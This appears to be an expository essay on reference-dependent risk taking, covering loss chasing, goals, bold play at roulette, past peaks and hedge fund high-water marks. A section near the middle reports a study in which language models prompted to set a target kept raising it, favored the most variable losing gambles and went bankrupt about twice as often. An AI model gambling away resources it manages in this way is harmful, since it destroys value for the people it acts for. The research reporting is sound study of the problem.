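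Everyone answered questions to check that they understood the odds. Some participants also rolled a die 18 times and colored a box for each result, using one color for the outcome with a one-in-six chance and another for everything else. A control group did the same exercise with odd and even numbers, which had nothing to do with their chance of swapping.

Heffetz combined the results with those of earlier experiments by Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 people. Attachment is the percentage of people who chose an item when they had received it, minus the percentage who chose it when they had received the other one.

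| Preparation | Attachment when a swap was likely | Attachment when a swap was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration, or an irrelevant one | 21 | 7 |
| Demonstration of the actual odds | 2 | 20 |

Only the people who had practiced with the actual odds behaved as the theory predicts. The difference between the two patterns has a p-value of 0.02, which Heffetz calls suggestive. Similar demonstrations made no significant difference in two experiments on how long people kept working at a dull counting task. The idea that beliefs need to sink in is therefore promising but not established. If it is right, people could understand a warning and still keep their old reference point.

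### Planning to stop, then carrying on

A person who has allowed for a possible loss should find it easy to stop when it comes. Yet the study by Heimer and colleagues discussed earlier found that people chase losses they had planned to accept. A working-paper version (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) describes a brokerage with 187,521 traders, most of whose trades were in currencies. Whenever traders opened a position, the broker required them to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically, but they could change these limits later.

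Traders most commonly set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and 46% used this strategy more often than any other. They planned to accept small losses and wait for larger gains. Once a position was losing, however, traders most often moved the loss limit farther away. When a position was winning, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. In the median position, after allowing for borrowed money, the gain limit was initially about 4 percentage points larger than the loss limit, but by the time the position closed, the loss limit was about 5.5 points larger.

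Traders might have changed their minds because they had learned something about the market. An experiment with fair coin tosses removed that explanation. Participants could bet 50 cents on each of up to 26 tosses and stop whenever they liked. One group had to set binding limits before starting. Of those who chose to play, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, with average limits of $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains.

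Another group made each decision as they went. After losing the first toss, its members were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue than after winning it. In a further experiment, participants set limits that they could later override, and 80.7% of those who reached a limit carried on.

Surprise can't explain the result, because everyone in these experiments knew that a fair coin sometimes loses. Kőszegi and Rabin's equilibrium can't explain it either, because it allows people to expect only what they will actually do. If someone's reference point is a plan to toss twice but stop if the first toss loses, and their value function is linear for gains and for losses but steeper for losses, they will stop after losing. The participants were apparently comparing their losses with something else, perhaps the amount they had started with.

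Heimer and colleagues explain the behavior with prospect theory, which assumes that people give too much weight to small probabilities. A plan to stop after losses and continue after wins turns a series of even bets into a long shot, and overweighting the small chance of a large win makes the plan attractive at the start. After the first loss, the next decision is another even bet, so the small probabilities matter less. Continuing then becomes tempting because the theory's value function is convex for losses, which favors taking risks.

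Some people seem to know that they may not keep to their plan. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could set binding limits. But they were just as willing to start when they knew they could override their limits, and most who reached a limit overrode it, so they seem to have trusted themselves too much.

### Can a warning prevent gambling?

The case for warning an agent about a loss depends on several assumptions. The agent must judge its position by what it expected, and the warning must make the loss seem likely enough. The new expectation must become the agent's reference point before the loss happens. The agent must also plan not to gamble, and keep to that plan.

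The evidence that people judge outcomes against their expectations is mixed. Sprenger's results support the idea, but in experiments with 930 people, Goette and colleagues rejected the expectations model's predictions about how the chance of a forced exchange should affect what people are willing to pay or accept. Forecasting a setback won't help an agent that judges itself by its starting point or past peak.

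Even if expectations set the reference point, an honest warning often can't change them enough. If the true chance of a fall is one in ten, a well-informed agent still expects to keep 100 with probability 0.9. In the running example, learning this lowers the average wealth it will give up, in exchange for a chance to recover, from 12.2 to 9.5. If the fall is more likely than not, an honest warning can stop the agent from taking the fair gamble. Warnings therefore help most when people keep taking risks that usually end in a loss, and least against rare disasters. Exaggerating the danger would have more effect at first, but people might stop believing the warnings.

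The warning also has to come early enough for people to absorb it. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Joaquim Silvestre in which people earned money and returned weeks later, knowing that they might lose some of it. Most avoided risk even when a loss was likely, whereas prospect theory predicts that they would seek risk if they measured losses from their current wealth. The result fits the idea that the warning had lowered their reference point, but it doesn't by itself prove that the warning caused their caution. Heffetz's results suggest that time may matter less than practice. An investor who has worked through a simulated loss may be better prepared than one who has only signed a risk disclosure.

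Kőszegi and Rabin assume that an agent that has absorbed the warning picks the best plan it can carry out, which would rule out the fair gamble when the fall is likely enough. But an agent that expects to chase its losses can take the warning into account and still plan to chase them. The assumption also requires the agent to know how it will feel. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that people underestimate how quickly their reference point will adjust to a choice, and Goette and colleagues suggest that a failure to foresee feelings of gain and loss may explain their results. Such an agent may not realize that accepting the loss in advance would make it easier to bear.

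The weakest assumption is that people will keep to their plan. The participants in the coin-toss experiments knew the odds, and many had chosen in advance the most they would lose, but most of those who could override their limits did so. Binding limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the person feels after a loss. Nonbinding limits may even do harm if they persuade people to start gambling. Heimer and colleagues raise this concern about a European rule that requires investment firms to notify clients whose portfolios have lost 10% since the start of the quarter. Clients may take more risk because they trust themselves to stop when the notice arrives. Heimer and colleagues did not test the rule.

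They did find a promising alternative that works after the loss. In a separate experiment, 160 people decided whether to start betting, and those who started saw the result of their first toss. The experimenters then asked them for the most they would be willing to lose or gain in total, rather than whether they wanted to continue. The answers implied that people would stop sooner after losses than after gains, as the earlier participants had planned to do, and did not differ significantly between those who had won the first toss and those who had lost it. For those who had lost, the question directed attention to where they might end up instead of to the lost toss, without giving them new information about the odds.

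## Goals and aspirations as reference points

Researchers call a goal that works as a reference point an aspiration level. An agent can aim for 150 without expecting to reach it. If it judges itself by that goal, it has been in the loss domain since it set the goal, even if it has always had 60 and never lost anything. Warning it that it will probably fall short may not help, because it may have known that from the start and still want 150.

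### A zero point or a threshold

Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argue in *Goals as Reference Points* that a goal becomes the zero point of prospect theory's value function, with the same loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around it. One of their examples, repeated in the online course notes *Reference dependence*, involves two people who usually do 25 sit-ups. Suppose, for illustration, that one aims for 30 and the other for 40, and both stop at 35. Both did 10 more than usual, but relative to their goals, the first has a gain and the second a loss.

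A goal can also be a threshold that is worth something to cross. In the model that Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008) set out in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, the agent cares about its overall chances of success and failure as well as about the outcomes themselves:

value of a gamble = average utility of the outcomes + a × chance of reaching the goal − b × chance of missing it

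The chances of reaching and missing the goal add up to 1, so only the sum of a and b affects the agent's choices, and that sum works like a bonus for reaching the goal. Diecidue and Van De Ven show that the model is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the goal.

The two accounts predict gambling in different situations. The table gives the smallest chance of winning at which an agent with a goal of 150 would accept each gamble if it were the only one on offer. The first agent uses the exponential value function with its zero point at 150. The second values money in proportion to its amount and adds a bonus worth 30 for reaching 150. The third cares only about reaching 150.

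| Wealth and gamble | Fair chance | Goal as zero point | Money plus a bonus | Only the goal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 60, stakes it all to reach 150 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 | Any chance |
| Has 60, risks 10 to win 10 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| Has 149, risks 10 to win the missing 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | Any chance |
| Has 155, risks 10 to win 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Only a sure win |

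When they are far below the goal, all three agents accept bad odds on a gamble that could take them all the way to it. Only the first also accepts slightly bad odds on a bet that would leave it well short of the goal even if it won, because its value curve bends throughout the loss domain.

The two agents differ most just below the goal. The exponential curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so the first agent gambles only at nearly fair odds. The second will risk 10 for about a one-in-four chance of winning 1, a bet that loses 7.3 on average. The power function described earlier lies between the two because it has no jump but becomes infinitely steep at the reference point.

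Every agent becomes cautious just above the goal, the first because it is loss averse and the second because it fears losing the bonus. But the second agent is cautious only about bets that could take it below 150. With 155, it will risk 5 at even odds, while the first agent still needs a 0.51 chance of winning.

### Bold play in an unfavorable game

Suppose the third agent has 60, owes 150, and cares only about paying the debt. It can make as many even-money bets as it likes on an American roulette wheel, where red wins with probability 18/38. How should it bet?

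The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that when the odds are unfavorable, no strategy gives an agent a better chance of reaching its goal than bold play. The agent always bets everything it has or the amount it still needs, whichever is smaller. Siegrist retraces their argument in *How to Gamble If You Must*.

Here the agent starts by betting all 60. If it wins, it has 120 and bets the missing 30. If it loses that bet, it has 90 and bets 60. If it loses again, it has 30 and bets everything, and a win returns it to 60, where the sequence starts over. With p for the chance of winning a bet, q for the chance of losing it, and F for the chance of getting from 60 to 150:

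F = p² + p²q + p²q²F

The first term covers two wins in a row, the second covers a win, a loss and then a win, and the third covers a return to 60. Solving the equation gives F = p²(1 + q) / (1 − p²q²), or 0.365. At fair odds the chance would be 0.40, so the house edge lowers the bold agent's chance by only 3.5 percentage points. Smaller bets give a much lower chance of success.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 150 | Average number of bets | Average final wealth |
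|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.365 | 2 | 54.8 |
| 30 | 0.338 | 6 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 49 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 0.000076 | 1,140 | 0.01 |

An agent loses 1/19 of each unit it stakes, on average. A bold player stakes about 99 in total, so it loses about 5 on average. An agent that bets 1 at a time stakes about 1,140 in total and loses nearly all of its 60 to the house edge. It reaches 150 less than once in 10,000 attempts.

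One can prove that bold play is best by giving each level of wealth a score equal to the bold player's chance of success from there. If no single bet, of any size, can raise the average score, then no strategy can raise it above its starting value. The final score is 1 for success and 0 for ruin, so its average is the strategy's chance of success, which therefore can't exceed the bold player's. Siegrist shows that no single bet can raise the average score, first for wealth at zero and at the goal, then for halves, quarters, eighths and so on of the goal, and uses a continuity argument for everything in between.

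Bold play is optimal, but other strategies can do equally well. The agent could first try to reach 75, half its goal, with a first bet of only 15, and stake everything once it got there. Its chance of success would still be 0.365, so a modest first bet doesn't show that an agent has given up on its goal.

A limit of 10 on each bet would deter the agent whose goal is the zero point of an exponential curve, because its chance of reaching the goal would be 0.229, just below the 0.236 it requires. The agent for which only the goal counts would bet under any limit, because it has no chance of reaching the goal otherwise. With a limit of 1, it would almost certainly lose everything, though more slowly.

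Bold play is best only because the odds are bad. If red won with probability 20/38 and all bets had to be whole numbers, the best strategy would be to bet 1 at a time. The agent would then reach 150 with probability 0.998, compared with 0.435 if it played boldly. But it would need about 1,700 bets on average, so a deadline could force it to bet boldly even in a favorable game.

### Do people treat goals as reference points?

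Some of the best evidence comes from marathon runners, whose goals and results are both measured in minutes. In a large field study, *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, Markle, Wu and colleagues (2018) measured how runners' satisfaction varied with the difference between their goal time and their finishing time. Missing the goal reduced satisfaction more than beating it by the same margin raised it, and each further minute on either side of the goal mattered less, as Heath and colleagues had proposed. But satisfaction also jumped at the goal, which the threshold model can produce and the prospect theory curve can't. The goal therefore seems to have been both a zero point and a threshold for these runners.

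In another marathon study, Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu (2017) looked at performance instead of feelings. Among nearly 10 million finishing times, they found unusually many just under round numbers such as four hours. Finishing times alone don't show which runners had aimed for four hours, but they do show that many made an extra effort to finish just under it.

People also cheat most when they are close to a goal. In *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found that goals encouraged unethical behavior whether or not money depended on them, and that the link was particularly strong among people who had fallen just short. A jump in value at the goal would explain this, and so would a value curve that becomes very steep there.

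The threshold model does less well when researchers choose the threshold for people. Many have assumed that people have an aspiration level of zero, so that avoiding any loss is worth something in itself. If so, a tiny improvement that moves an outcome from just below zero to just above it should have an outsized effect on choices. In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) tested for this effect in two experiments and found no support for it. Their result suggests that a number doesn't become a threshold just because it separates gains from losses. It tells us little about marathon runners, who had a goal of their own and months to grow attached to it.

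### Experiments on goals and risk

To find out whether goals make people gamble, researchers have to give people goals and watch what risks they take, since satisfaction after a race doesn't show this. Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu did so in "Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making" (2009). As Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) report in *Goals Gone Wild*, a review of the harms of goal setting, people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with vague or easier ones. In negotiations, goals led them to make larger demands, which destroyed value.

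A large demand is a gamble because the other side may walk away. Suppose a negotiator can demand any share of 100, and the chance of acceptance is 100% minus the share demanded. Demanding 50 earns the highest average, 25. A negotiator who cares only about getting 70 will demand 70, which fails 70% of the time and earns an average of 21. If 70 is the zero point of the exponential curve, the negotiator will demand about 57, which earns an average of 24.5. In this example, the negotiator's average loss is small in both cases, but the two sides together lose more because each failed negotiation destroys the whole 100.

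Ordóñez and colleagues also cite work by Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec in which ambitious goals caused more negotiations to end without agreement. Ordóñez and colleagues blame goals for several disasters too, including the deaths of eight climbers on Mount Everest in 1996, after two experienced guides became fixated on reaching the summit. These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments because people look for a reckless goal after a disaster but seldom after a success.

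In a four-round simulated stock market, Xie, Xie and colleagues told some subjects to do their best and gave others a specific goal (*Dynamic Decision-Making under Simulated Realistic Risk Situations*, 2009). Those with a specific goal took more risk. Whether subjects had reached a minimum requirement affected their risk-taking throughout, but whether they had reached the goal affected it only in the last round, a pattern Xie and colleagues call a last-ditch effect. This timing makes sense if people still hope to reach the goal without taking extra risk while several rounds remain.

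Not all experiments find that people gamble for resurrection when they fall short of a goal. In three experiments reported in *Decision-Making Under Risk* (Yang, 2005), students at the University of Georgia played an investment game with financial goals. When they were losing, they became more cautious as their wealth fell. Their attitude to risk also reversed when they came very close to the goal. A threshold could produce this reversal, but it would not make people more cautious as they fell further behind.

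Taking more risk to reach a goal can be sensible. If someone will lose their home unless they find the rent by Friday, a gamble with poor odds may be their best choice, even if they have no unusual feelings about losses. *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* tested how well people make such decisions by giving subjects a minimum goal to meet. Their choices came close to the mathematically best solution. For 63% of them, the best-fitting model was a version of prospect theory in which the reference point depended on the distance to the goal. This is some evidence that people are good at pursuing a target, but it doesn't show whether the target was worth the risk.

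### When a missed goal is kept

Suppose the agent at 60 has a reference point of 150. If the reference point moved 42% of the way toward the agent's present position each period, the distance between them would shrink from 90 to 18 in three periods. If the 150 is a goal and the agent keeps it, the distance stays at 90, and at each new opportunity the agent is willing to give up as much as 24.6 in average wealth for a chance of success. Lowering the goal to 105 would reduce that maximum to 13.5, and replacing it with the present position would reduce it to zero.

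There is much less evidence on when people lower a goal than on how goals affect them. *Aspirations as reference points* cites evidence that people adjust their reference points, but they can raise them as well as lower them. When people lower a goal probably depends a good deal on the kind of goal. A runner who misses a target time may be unhappy, but the race is over and no gamble can change the result. Someone who wants to recover their savings has no fixed end point, so they can keep trying for years. A deadline can end pursuit of a goal, though the last-ditch effect suggests that some people will gamble just before it. If an employer or lender has set the goal, the agent may be unable to lower it.

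Failure can also make people doubt themselves. Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack in which people with a challenging goal did better on a test of attention or intelligence but doubted their ability afterward. Since people put less effort into tasks they think they can't do, some may drop a missed goal altogether, which would stop them from gambling to reach it but might also stop them from trying.

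An agent that reaches its goal can restart the process by raising the goal. Suppose the bold roulette player gets from 60 to 150 and then decides it wants 200. Its chance of getting there before going broke is 0.72, so its overall chance of success falls from 0.365 to 0.26. If it keeps playing and raises the goal after every success, it will eventually lose everything.

### Telling a language model to set a target

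In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), language models raised their goals in this way. In each round, a model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The gambles with the widest and narrowest spreads of results had the same average loss. Some prompts told the model to choose its own target balance and stopping point. Others told it to maximize its reward, gave it both instructions, or gave it neither. Six models played 2,400 games under each kind of prompt.

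| Outcome | No target in the prompt | Told to set a target |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | 18.6–18.8% | 35.7–35.8% |
| Choices of the most variable gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 47.8–49.8% |

Telling the models to set a target nearly doubled their bankruptcy rate, while telling them to maximize reward made no difference by itself. The increase from target-setting ranged from 0.3 to 33 percentage points across the six models and was clearly distinguishable from zero in five. Lee, Shin and colleagues also counted how often models raised targets they had stated outright. This happened in 25% to 37% of games with the target-setting instruction and almost never without it.

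Why this happened is harder to tell. A model told to choose a target may take the instruction as a hint that it is supposed to play, even though the best choice in a losing game is to leave at once. Longer play alone would cause more bankruptcies, but it would not explain the shift toward the most variable gamble. That shift could occur without a convex loss region, because Dubins and Savage's theorem suggests that an agent intent on reaching a target in an unfavorable game should prefer large swings. However, the models that kept raising their targets were not following any sensible plan for reaching one. The six models, which included GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were also far from the most capable available, and Lee, Shin and colleagues leave tests of frontier-scale models to future work.

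### The case for ambitious goals

People set ambitious goals because such goals often work. Even Ordóñez and colleagues, who want managers to treat goals like prescription drugs, accept that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance than vague or easy ones, as shown by hundreds of experiments covering dozens of tasks and thousands of people on four continents. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading advocates of goal setting, claim that people perform better the harder the goal is, as long as they are committed to it, can reach it and have no conflicting goals.

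The value function can explain why. If the agent at 60 is content with what it has, earning one more unit is worth 0.010 to it. With a goal of 100, the same unit reduces a loss and is worth 0.015, so the agent has 50% more reason to work for it. The effect weakens as the goal gets further away, because the loss curve flattens. With a goal of 150, the next unit is worth only 0.009. On this curve, a goal more than 81 units away gives the agent less reason to earn the next unit than having no goal.

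A distant goal may still motivate an agent that considers the whole project and not just the next step. Rising from 60 to 150 is worth 1.34 to an agent with that goal, but only 0.59 to one that measures the rise from where it started. Dividing the project into nearer goals could also give the agent a reason to take each step.

Ambitious goals can also correct excessive caution. With its reference point at 60, the agent refuses a coin toss that would win 100 or lose 50, though the bet gains 25 on average. With a goal of 150, it accepts. But it would also accept if the possible win were only 34, and that bet loses 8 on average. The goal makes the agent more willing to take risks of any kind, so whether it helps depends on the bets the agent is likely to be offered. An agent may respond to a goal by working harder if work can close the gap, but if only luck can close it, the agent can respond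 only by gambling.

People who choose their own goals don't always aim too high. In the model in *Be Ambitious or Lower Your Expectation*, a goal has value to a person in its own right, for instance as a signal to others, and some people do best to set a high goal and work hard, while others do best to set a low one. *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools* argues that people benefit from setting their own goals even though they revise them. Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm found that setting a low goal led women raising money for charity to raise more than setting no goal did, but setting a high goal did not lead them to raise more.

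Modest goals may also be common in workplaces. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large firms who chose their own goals and earned a reward only if they met them in full. Nearly half chose lower goals than the study's model predicted. An all-or-nothing reward makes a higher goal riskier, and these employees chose their goals before they had any losses to recover.

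## Past peaks, high-water marks and drawdowns

An agent that has fallen from 130 to 60 may compare itself with its peak, the best position it ever held. This reference point can rise but never comes down by itself. The agent's drawdown, the fall from its peak to its present position, is 70, or 54% of the peak.

A peak can also affect an agent that has no feelings about it. Many fund managers earn a bonus only when their fund reaches a new high, which can encourage them to gamble. Some investors must not let their wealth fall too far below its past peak, and this limit usually discourages gambling.

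### Do people compare prices with the peak?

Gneezy (2005), in *Updating the Reference Level*, ran an experiment on how earlier gains and losses affect the risks people take. His subjects showed the disposition effect, and their choices best fit the assumption that they measured gains and losses from the highest level reached so far.

*At the Top of the Mind* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two sets of British records. One came from a stockbroker and covered about 8,800 accounts between 2012 and 2016. The other came from the land registry for England and Wales and covered 2.4 million home purchases between 1995 and 2019, with values estimated each quarter from local price indexes. A price counted as a peak if it was the highest since the purchase and remained so for at least a week for shares, or three quarters for homes.

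| Present price | Chance of selling a share, on a day when the investor sold something | Chance of selling a home in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Below the purchase price | 11.4% | 0.75% |
| Above the purchase price, below the peak | 17.1% | 0.85% |
| Above both | 26.1% | 1.16% |

A share above both its purchase price and its past peak was 2.3 times as likely to be sold as one below both. Part of that difference comes from the purchase price. Among shares worth more than their owners had paid, passing the peak raised the chance of a sale by about half. A home above both prices was 55% more likely to be sold than one below both, or 96% more likely after allowing for the type of home and how long the owner had held it.

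Other prices matter too. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues controlled for the size of each gain and loss and for the price a day, a week, a month and a quarter earlier, the jump at the peak shrank from 9.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The jump at the previous day's price was almost as large, at 2.8 points. But each further 1% above the peak added 1.7 points, so the peak's total influence was larger than the jump alone.

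The peak's influence didn't clearly fade with time. Passing a peak from the current month raised the chance of a sale by about 40%, and passing one at least five months old raised it by about 55%. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that older peaks matter more, but it gives no sign that investors had adapted to the lower price.

### Regret or belief in a rebound

Owners might hold on to an asset that has fallen below its peak because they believe it is worth the peak price and expect the price to return there. Or they might regret not having sold at the peak and avoid a sale that would make the mistake final. Only the second explanation makes the peak a reference point in the sense used so far, because the first is a belief about the odds of a recovery.

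Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used the share data to test the explanations in two ways. They first compared peaks reached while the investor owned the share with peaks reached before the purchase, all within the past year. Passing a peak from the period of ownership raised the chance of a sale by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 4.0). Passing an earlier peak made no detectable difference (−0.2 points, interval −1.7 to 1.4). This fits the regret explanation, because people have no reason to regret failing to sell a share they didn't own.

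Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then looked at when investors bought more of a share they already held. Someone who expects a rebound should be more likely to buy after a larger fall from the peak, and investors were. They were less likely to buy after a larger fall from the purchase price. The researchers conclude that the evidence for belief in a rebound is strong. They consider the evidence for regret weaker, because people may simply pay more attention to peaks that occur while they own a share.

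Together, the two tests may support the regret explanation more strongly than that. Investors' willingness to buy more rose about as steeply after falls from peaks that came before their purchase as after falls from peaks during ownership, so they seem to have expected rebounds to the earlier peaks as well. If that belief also explained their reluctance to sell, they should have been reluctant to sell below the earlier peaks, but they weren't. Belief in a rebound probably explains the extra purchases, but having owned the share at its peak seems to have a separate effect on sales.

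Investors who did expect a rebound were wrong on average. Over the following year, the shares they sold above a peak beat the main British share index by 2.0%, while those they kept below a peak lagged it by 1.3%.

But people can keep a falling share without seeking a long shot. Someone who does nothing after their share drops from 130 to 60 keeps the risk they already had, and next week the price is roughly as likely to rise as to fall. To lengthen the odds, they would have to sell and buy something that could more than double in value. If they never sell until the price is back at 130, their plan as a whole amounts to a break-even gamble, though they may not think of it as one. The records show that people hold on below a peak, but not that they look for longer odds there.

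### A contract that pays only for new highs

Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, usually charge an annual management fee of about 2% of the fund's value and a performance fee of about 20% of profits. Under most contracts, the manager earns the performance fee only on profits above a high-water mark, the highest value the fund has reached.

Suppose a fund rises from 100 to 130, falls to 60 and climbs back to 130. The manager earns a performance fee of 6 on the first rise. With a high-water mark at 130, the manager earns nothing on the climb back. Otherwise the manager would earn another 14, although the investors would be no richer than before the fall. As Drechsler explains in a summary of *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, the mark ensures that investors never pay performance fees on more than the fund's largest total gain.

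The drawback of a high-water mark is that a manager whose fund has fallen from 130 to 60 must more than double it before earning another performance fee. The manager shares in gains above 130 but bears none of the losses below it. This gives the manager a motive to gamble, even without a dislike of losses or a value function that is convex over them.

This motive becomes extreme when the contract is about to end. Suppose the manager can take one last fair gamble with the whole fund and cares only about the average fee. A gamble that brings the fund back to exactly 130 earns no fee. A 0.23 chance of 260 earns an average fee of 6.0, and a 0.046 chance of 1,300 earns 10.8, so the manager prefers longer odds. An agent with the exponential value function stops at the reference point, but this manager wants to go as far past it as possible.

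### Why the lack of a deadline changes the result

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, showed that this extreme gambling disappears if the contract has no fixed end date. A manager who cares only about average fees then keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, however far the fund is below the mark. They concluded that one-sided pay produces a taste for gambling only when combined with a deadline.

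To see why, suppose there is no management fee and nobody can dismiss the manager while the fund has money. When the fund is at 60, the job is worth something because the fund may recover and earn performance fees for years. If the fund is empty, the job is worth nothing. The manager therefore has something to lose, which was not true just before the contract ended.

How much there is to lose depends only on the ratio of the fund to its mark. Say the job is worth a fraction f as much when the fund is at half its mark as when it is at the mark. A fund at a quarter of its mark has to double to reach a half, and then double again. The same investments are available for both steps and no deadline is closer during the second, so each step multiplies the value by the same factor. At a quarter of the mark, the job must be worth f × f. This pattern gives a power function:

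value of the job = value at the mark × (fund / mark)^η

Drechsler (2011), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, gives the exponent η (the Greek letter eta) as

η = d / (d + S²/2)

Here d is the rate at which future fees lose value to the manager. It equals the manager's impatience, plus the rate at which investors withdraw money, plus the yearly chance that the fund closes for an unrelated reason, minus the interest rate. S is the Sharpe ratio, which is the risky asset's average return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility. If d is 18% a year and S is 0.2, η is 0.9.

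As long as the risky asset has a higher average return than the safe one, η is below 1 and the curve is concave, so the manager turns down fair gambles. An investor whose value curve is a concave power function keeps the same fraction of their wealth in risky assets however wealthy they are, which is why the manager's risk stays constant as the fund falls.

The next table compares one fair gamble under the two kinds of contract, for a fund at 60 with a mark of 130. In the last column, the contract continues after the gamble and η is 0.9.

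| Choice | Chance of winning | Average fee if the contract then ends | Value if it continues (job at the mark = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | – | 0 | 49.9 |
| All or nothing for 130 | 0.46 | 0 | 46.2 |
| All or nothing for 260 | 0.23 | 6.0 | 43.8 |
| All or nothing for 1,300 | 0.046 | 10.8 | 42.0 |

The order of the gambles reverses between the two columns. A manager whose contract is ending prefers the longest shot available, while one whose contract has no end date prefers not to gamble.

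The extreme risk-taking in Jennifer Carpenter's model, described earlier, also depends on a fixed evaluation date. *Managerial Risk Incentives* reports that as that date moves farther into the future, the share of the portfolio that a manager with constant relative risk aversion puts in risky assets approaches what the same manager would choose without the option-like contract.

Constant risk can still be high. With a 20% performance fee, the Panageas and Westerfield model has a finite solution only if η is above about 0.8. The manager then holds at least five times as much of the risky asset as an investor with logarithmic utility, a common benchmark for moderate caution. In the example, the manager holds ten times as much. A manager with poor investments may take even more risk. As the Sharpe ratio falls toward zero, η approaches 1, the curve straightens, and the manager has less reason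 to protect the fund's future.

### What the manager loses on dismissal

Few investors would keep a manager after a fall from 130 to 60. *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure* (Braun and Roche, 2017) quotes a remark by the economists Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou that managers often lose their jobs after a drawdown of more than about 25%, here a fall below 97.5.

Drechsler adds dismissal to the model. Investors fire the manager when the fund falls to a set fraction of its mark, and the manager then receives an outside payoff, such as the value of starting another fund. With no management fee, the solution is

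amount in the risky asset = c × (fund value − D)

where c is Panageas and Westerfield's constant fraction. If D is positive, the manager reduces the risky share as the fund falls. If D is negative, the manager increases it.

The sign of D depends on whether dismissal leaves the manager worse off. Suppose dismissal comes at 52, which is 40% of the mark. If nobody could fire the manager, the job at that point would be worth 0.4^0.9, or 44% of its value at the mark. If the outside payoff is also 44% of that value, dismissal leaves the manager no better or worse off, so D is zero and the risky share is constant. Dismissal is a penalty if the payoff is lower and a reward if it is higher. The table gives the risky share as a multiple of c.

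| Fund value | Dismissal pays nothing (D = 52) | Dismissal pays 44% (D = 0) | Dismissal pays 48% (D = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

In this example, the retreat is drastic but the gambling is mild. The gambling is stronger if investors wait longer to act. If dismissal pays 20% and comes only when the fund falls to 13, the risky share is 8% above c when the fund is at 130 and 52% above c when it is at 20.

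A stricter dismissal rule can also make a manager who gambles become cautious. Suppose dismissal still pays 48% but happens when the fund falls to 65. Keeping the job at that point would be worth 54%, so dismissal is now a penalty. D becomes 13, and the manager reduces risk as the fund falls.

Fees that continue below the mark give the manager another reason to be careful. In Drechsler's model, if the steady management fees are worth more than the outside payoff, the manager cuts risk to zero at the dismissal point and keeps collecting fees instead of trying to recover the losses. Higher management fees can still raise risk near the mark, because they drain the fund and make its distant future less valuable.

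Investors who respond to losses by withdrawing some of their money can encourage the gambling that a threat of dismissal would have prevented. If they start withdrawing more once the fund has fallen past a certain level, the future matters less to the manager, and risk jumps at that level. In Drechsler's solution, risk rises by the same proportion as d, so if faster withdrawals raise d from 18% to 27%, risk jumps by half. Above that level, the manager is more careful, to avoid reaching it.

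In Drechsler's model, a manager far below the high-water mark never chooses to quit and start afresh, because staying and taking more risk is always better. But if investors cap the share of the fund held in risky assets, a manager who can't take enough risk to make recovery likely may prefer to leave. The manager will leave sooner if the cap is lower or the outside payoff is higher.

### Other models of the fee contract

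Lan, Wang and Yang reach similar conclusions about dismissal. In *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (2013), even a manager who does not dislike risk borrows less after losses, to avoid liquidation. In an earlier draft, the manager takes as much risk as lenders allow when liquidation is unlikely.

To simplify the mathematics, Drechsler makes the management fee proportional to the high-water mark, so it doesn't shrink when the fund loses money. Braun and Roche make it proportional to the fund's actual value, as in real contracts. In their basic model, which has no dismissal rule, the share invested in risky assets then rises at an increasing rate as the fund loses value. A higher management fee increases the risk further, because it insures part of the manager's income.

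Adding a dismissal rule also changes their result. If the management fee is small and dismissal comes early, the manager reduces risk as the fund falls. If the fee is large and dismissal comes late, risk first rises and then falls as dismissal gets closer. The models differ on the effect of a management fee, but in all of them a manager with a job worth keeping takes less risk when close to losing it.

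Braun and Roche also find that a manager just below the mark has a reason to be cautious. Every new high raises the level the manager must pass to earn the next fee, so a manager with a long career ahead does better to pass the mark often and by small amounts than to rise far above it.

### What funds do below the mark

de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, studied 3,845 hedge funds between 1994 and 2006. Funds below their mark might differ from other funds in many ways, for instance because their managers are less able. To get around this, the researchers used market movements that no single manager controls. A fall in a market pushes funds with some strategies further below their marks than others, and the researchers compared each fund with itself at other times.

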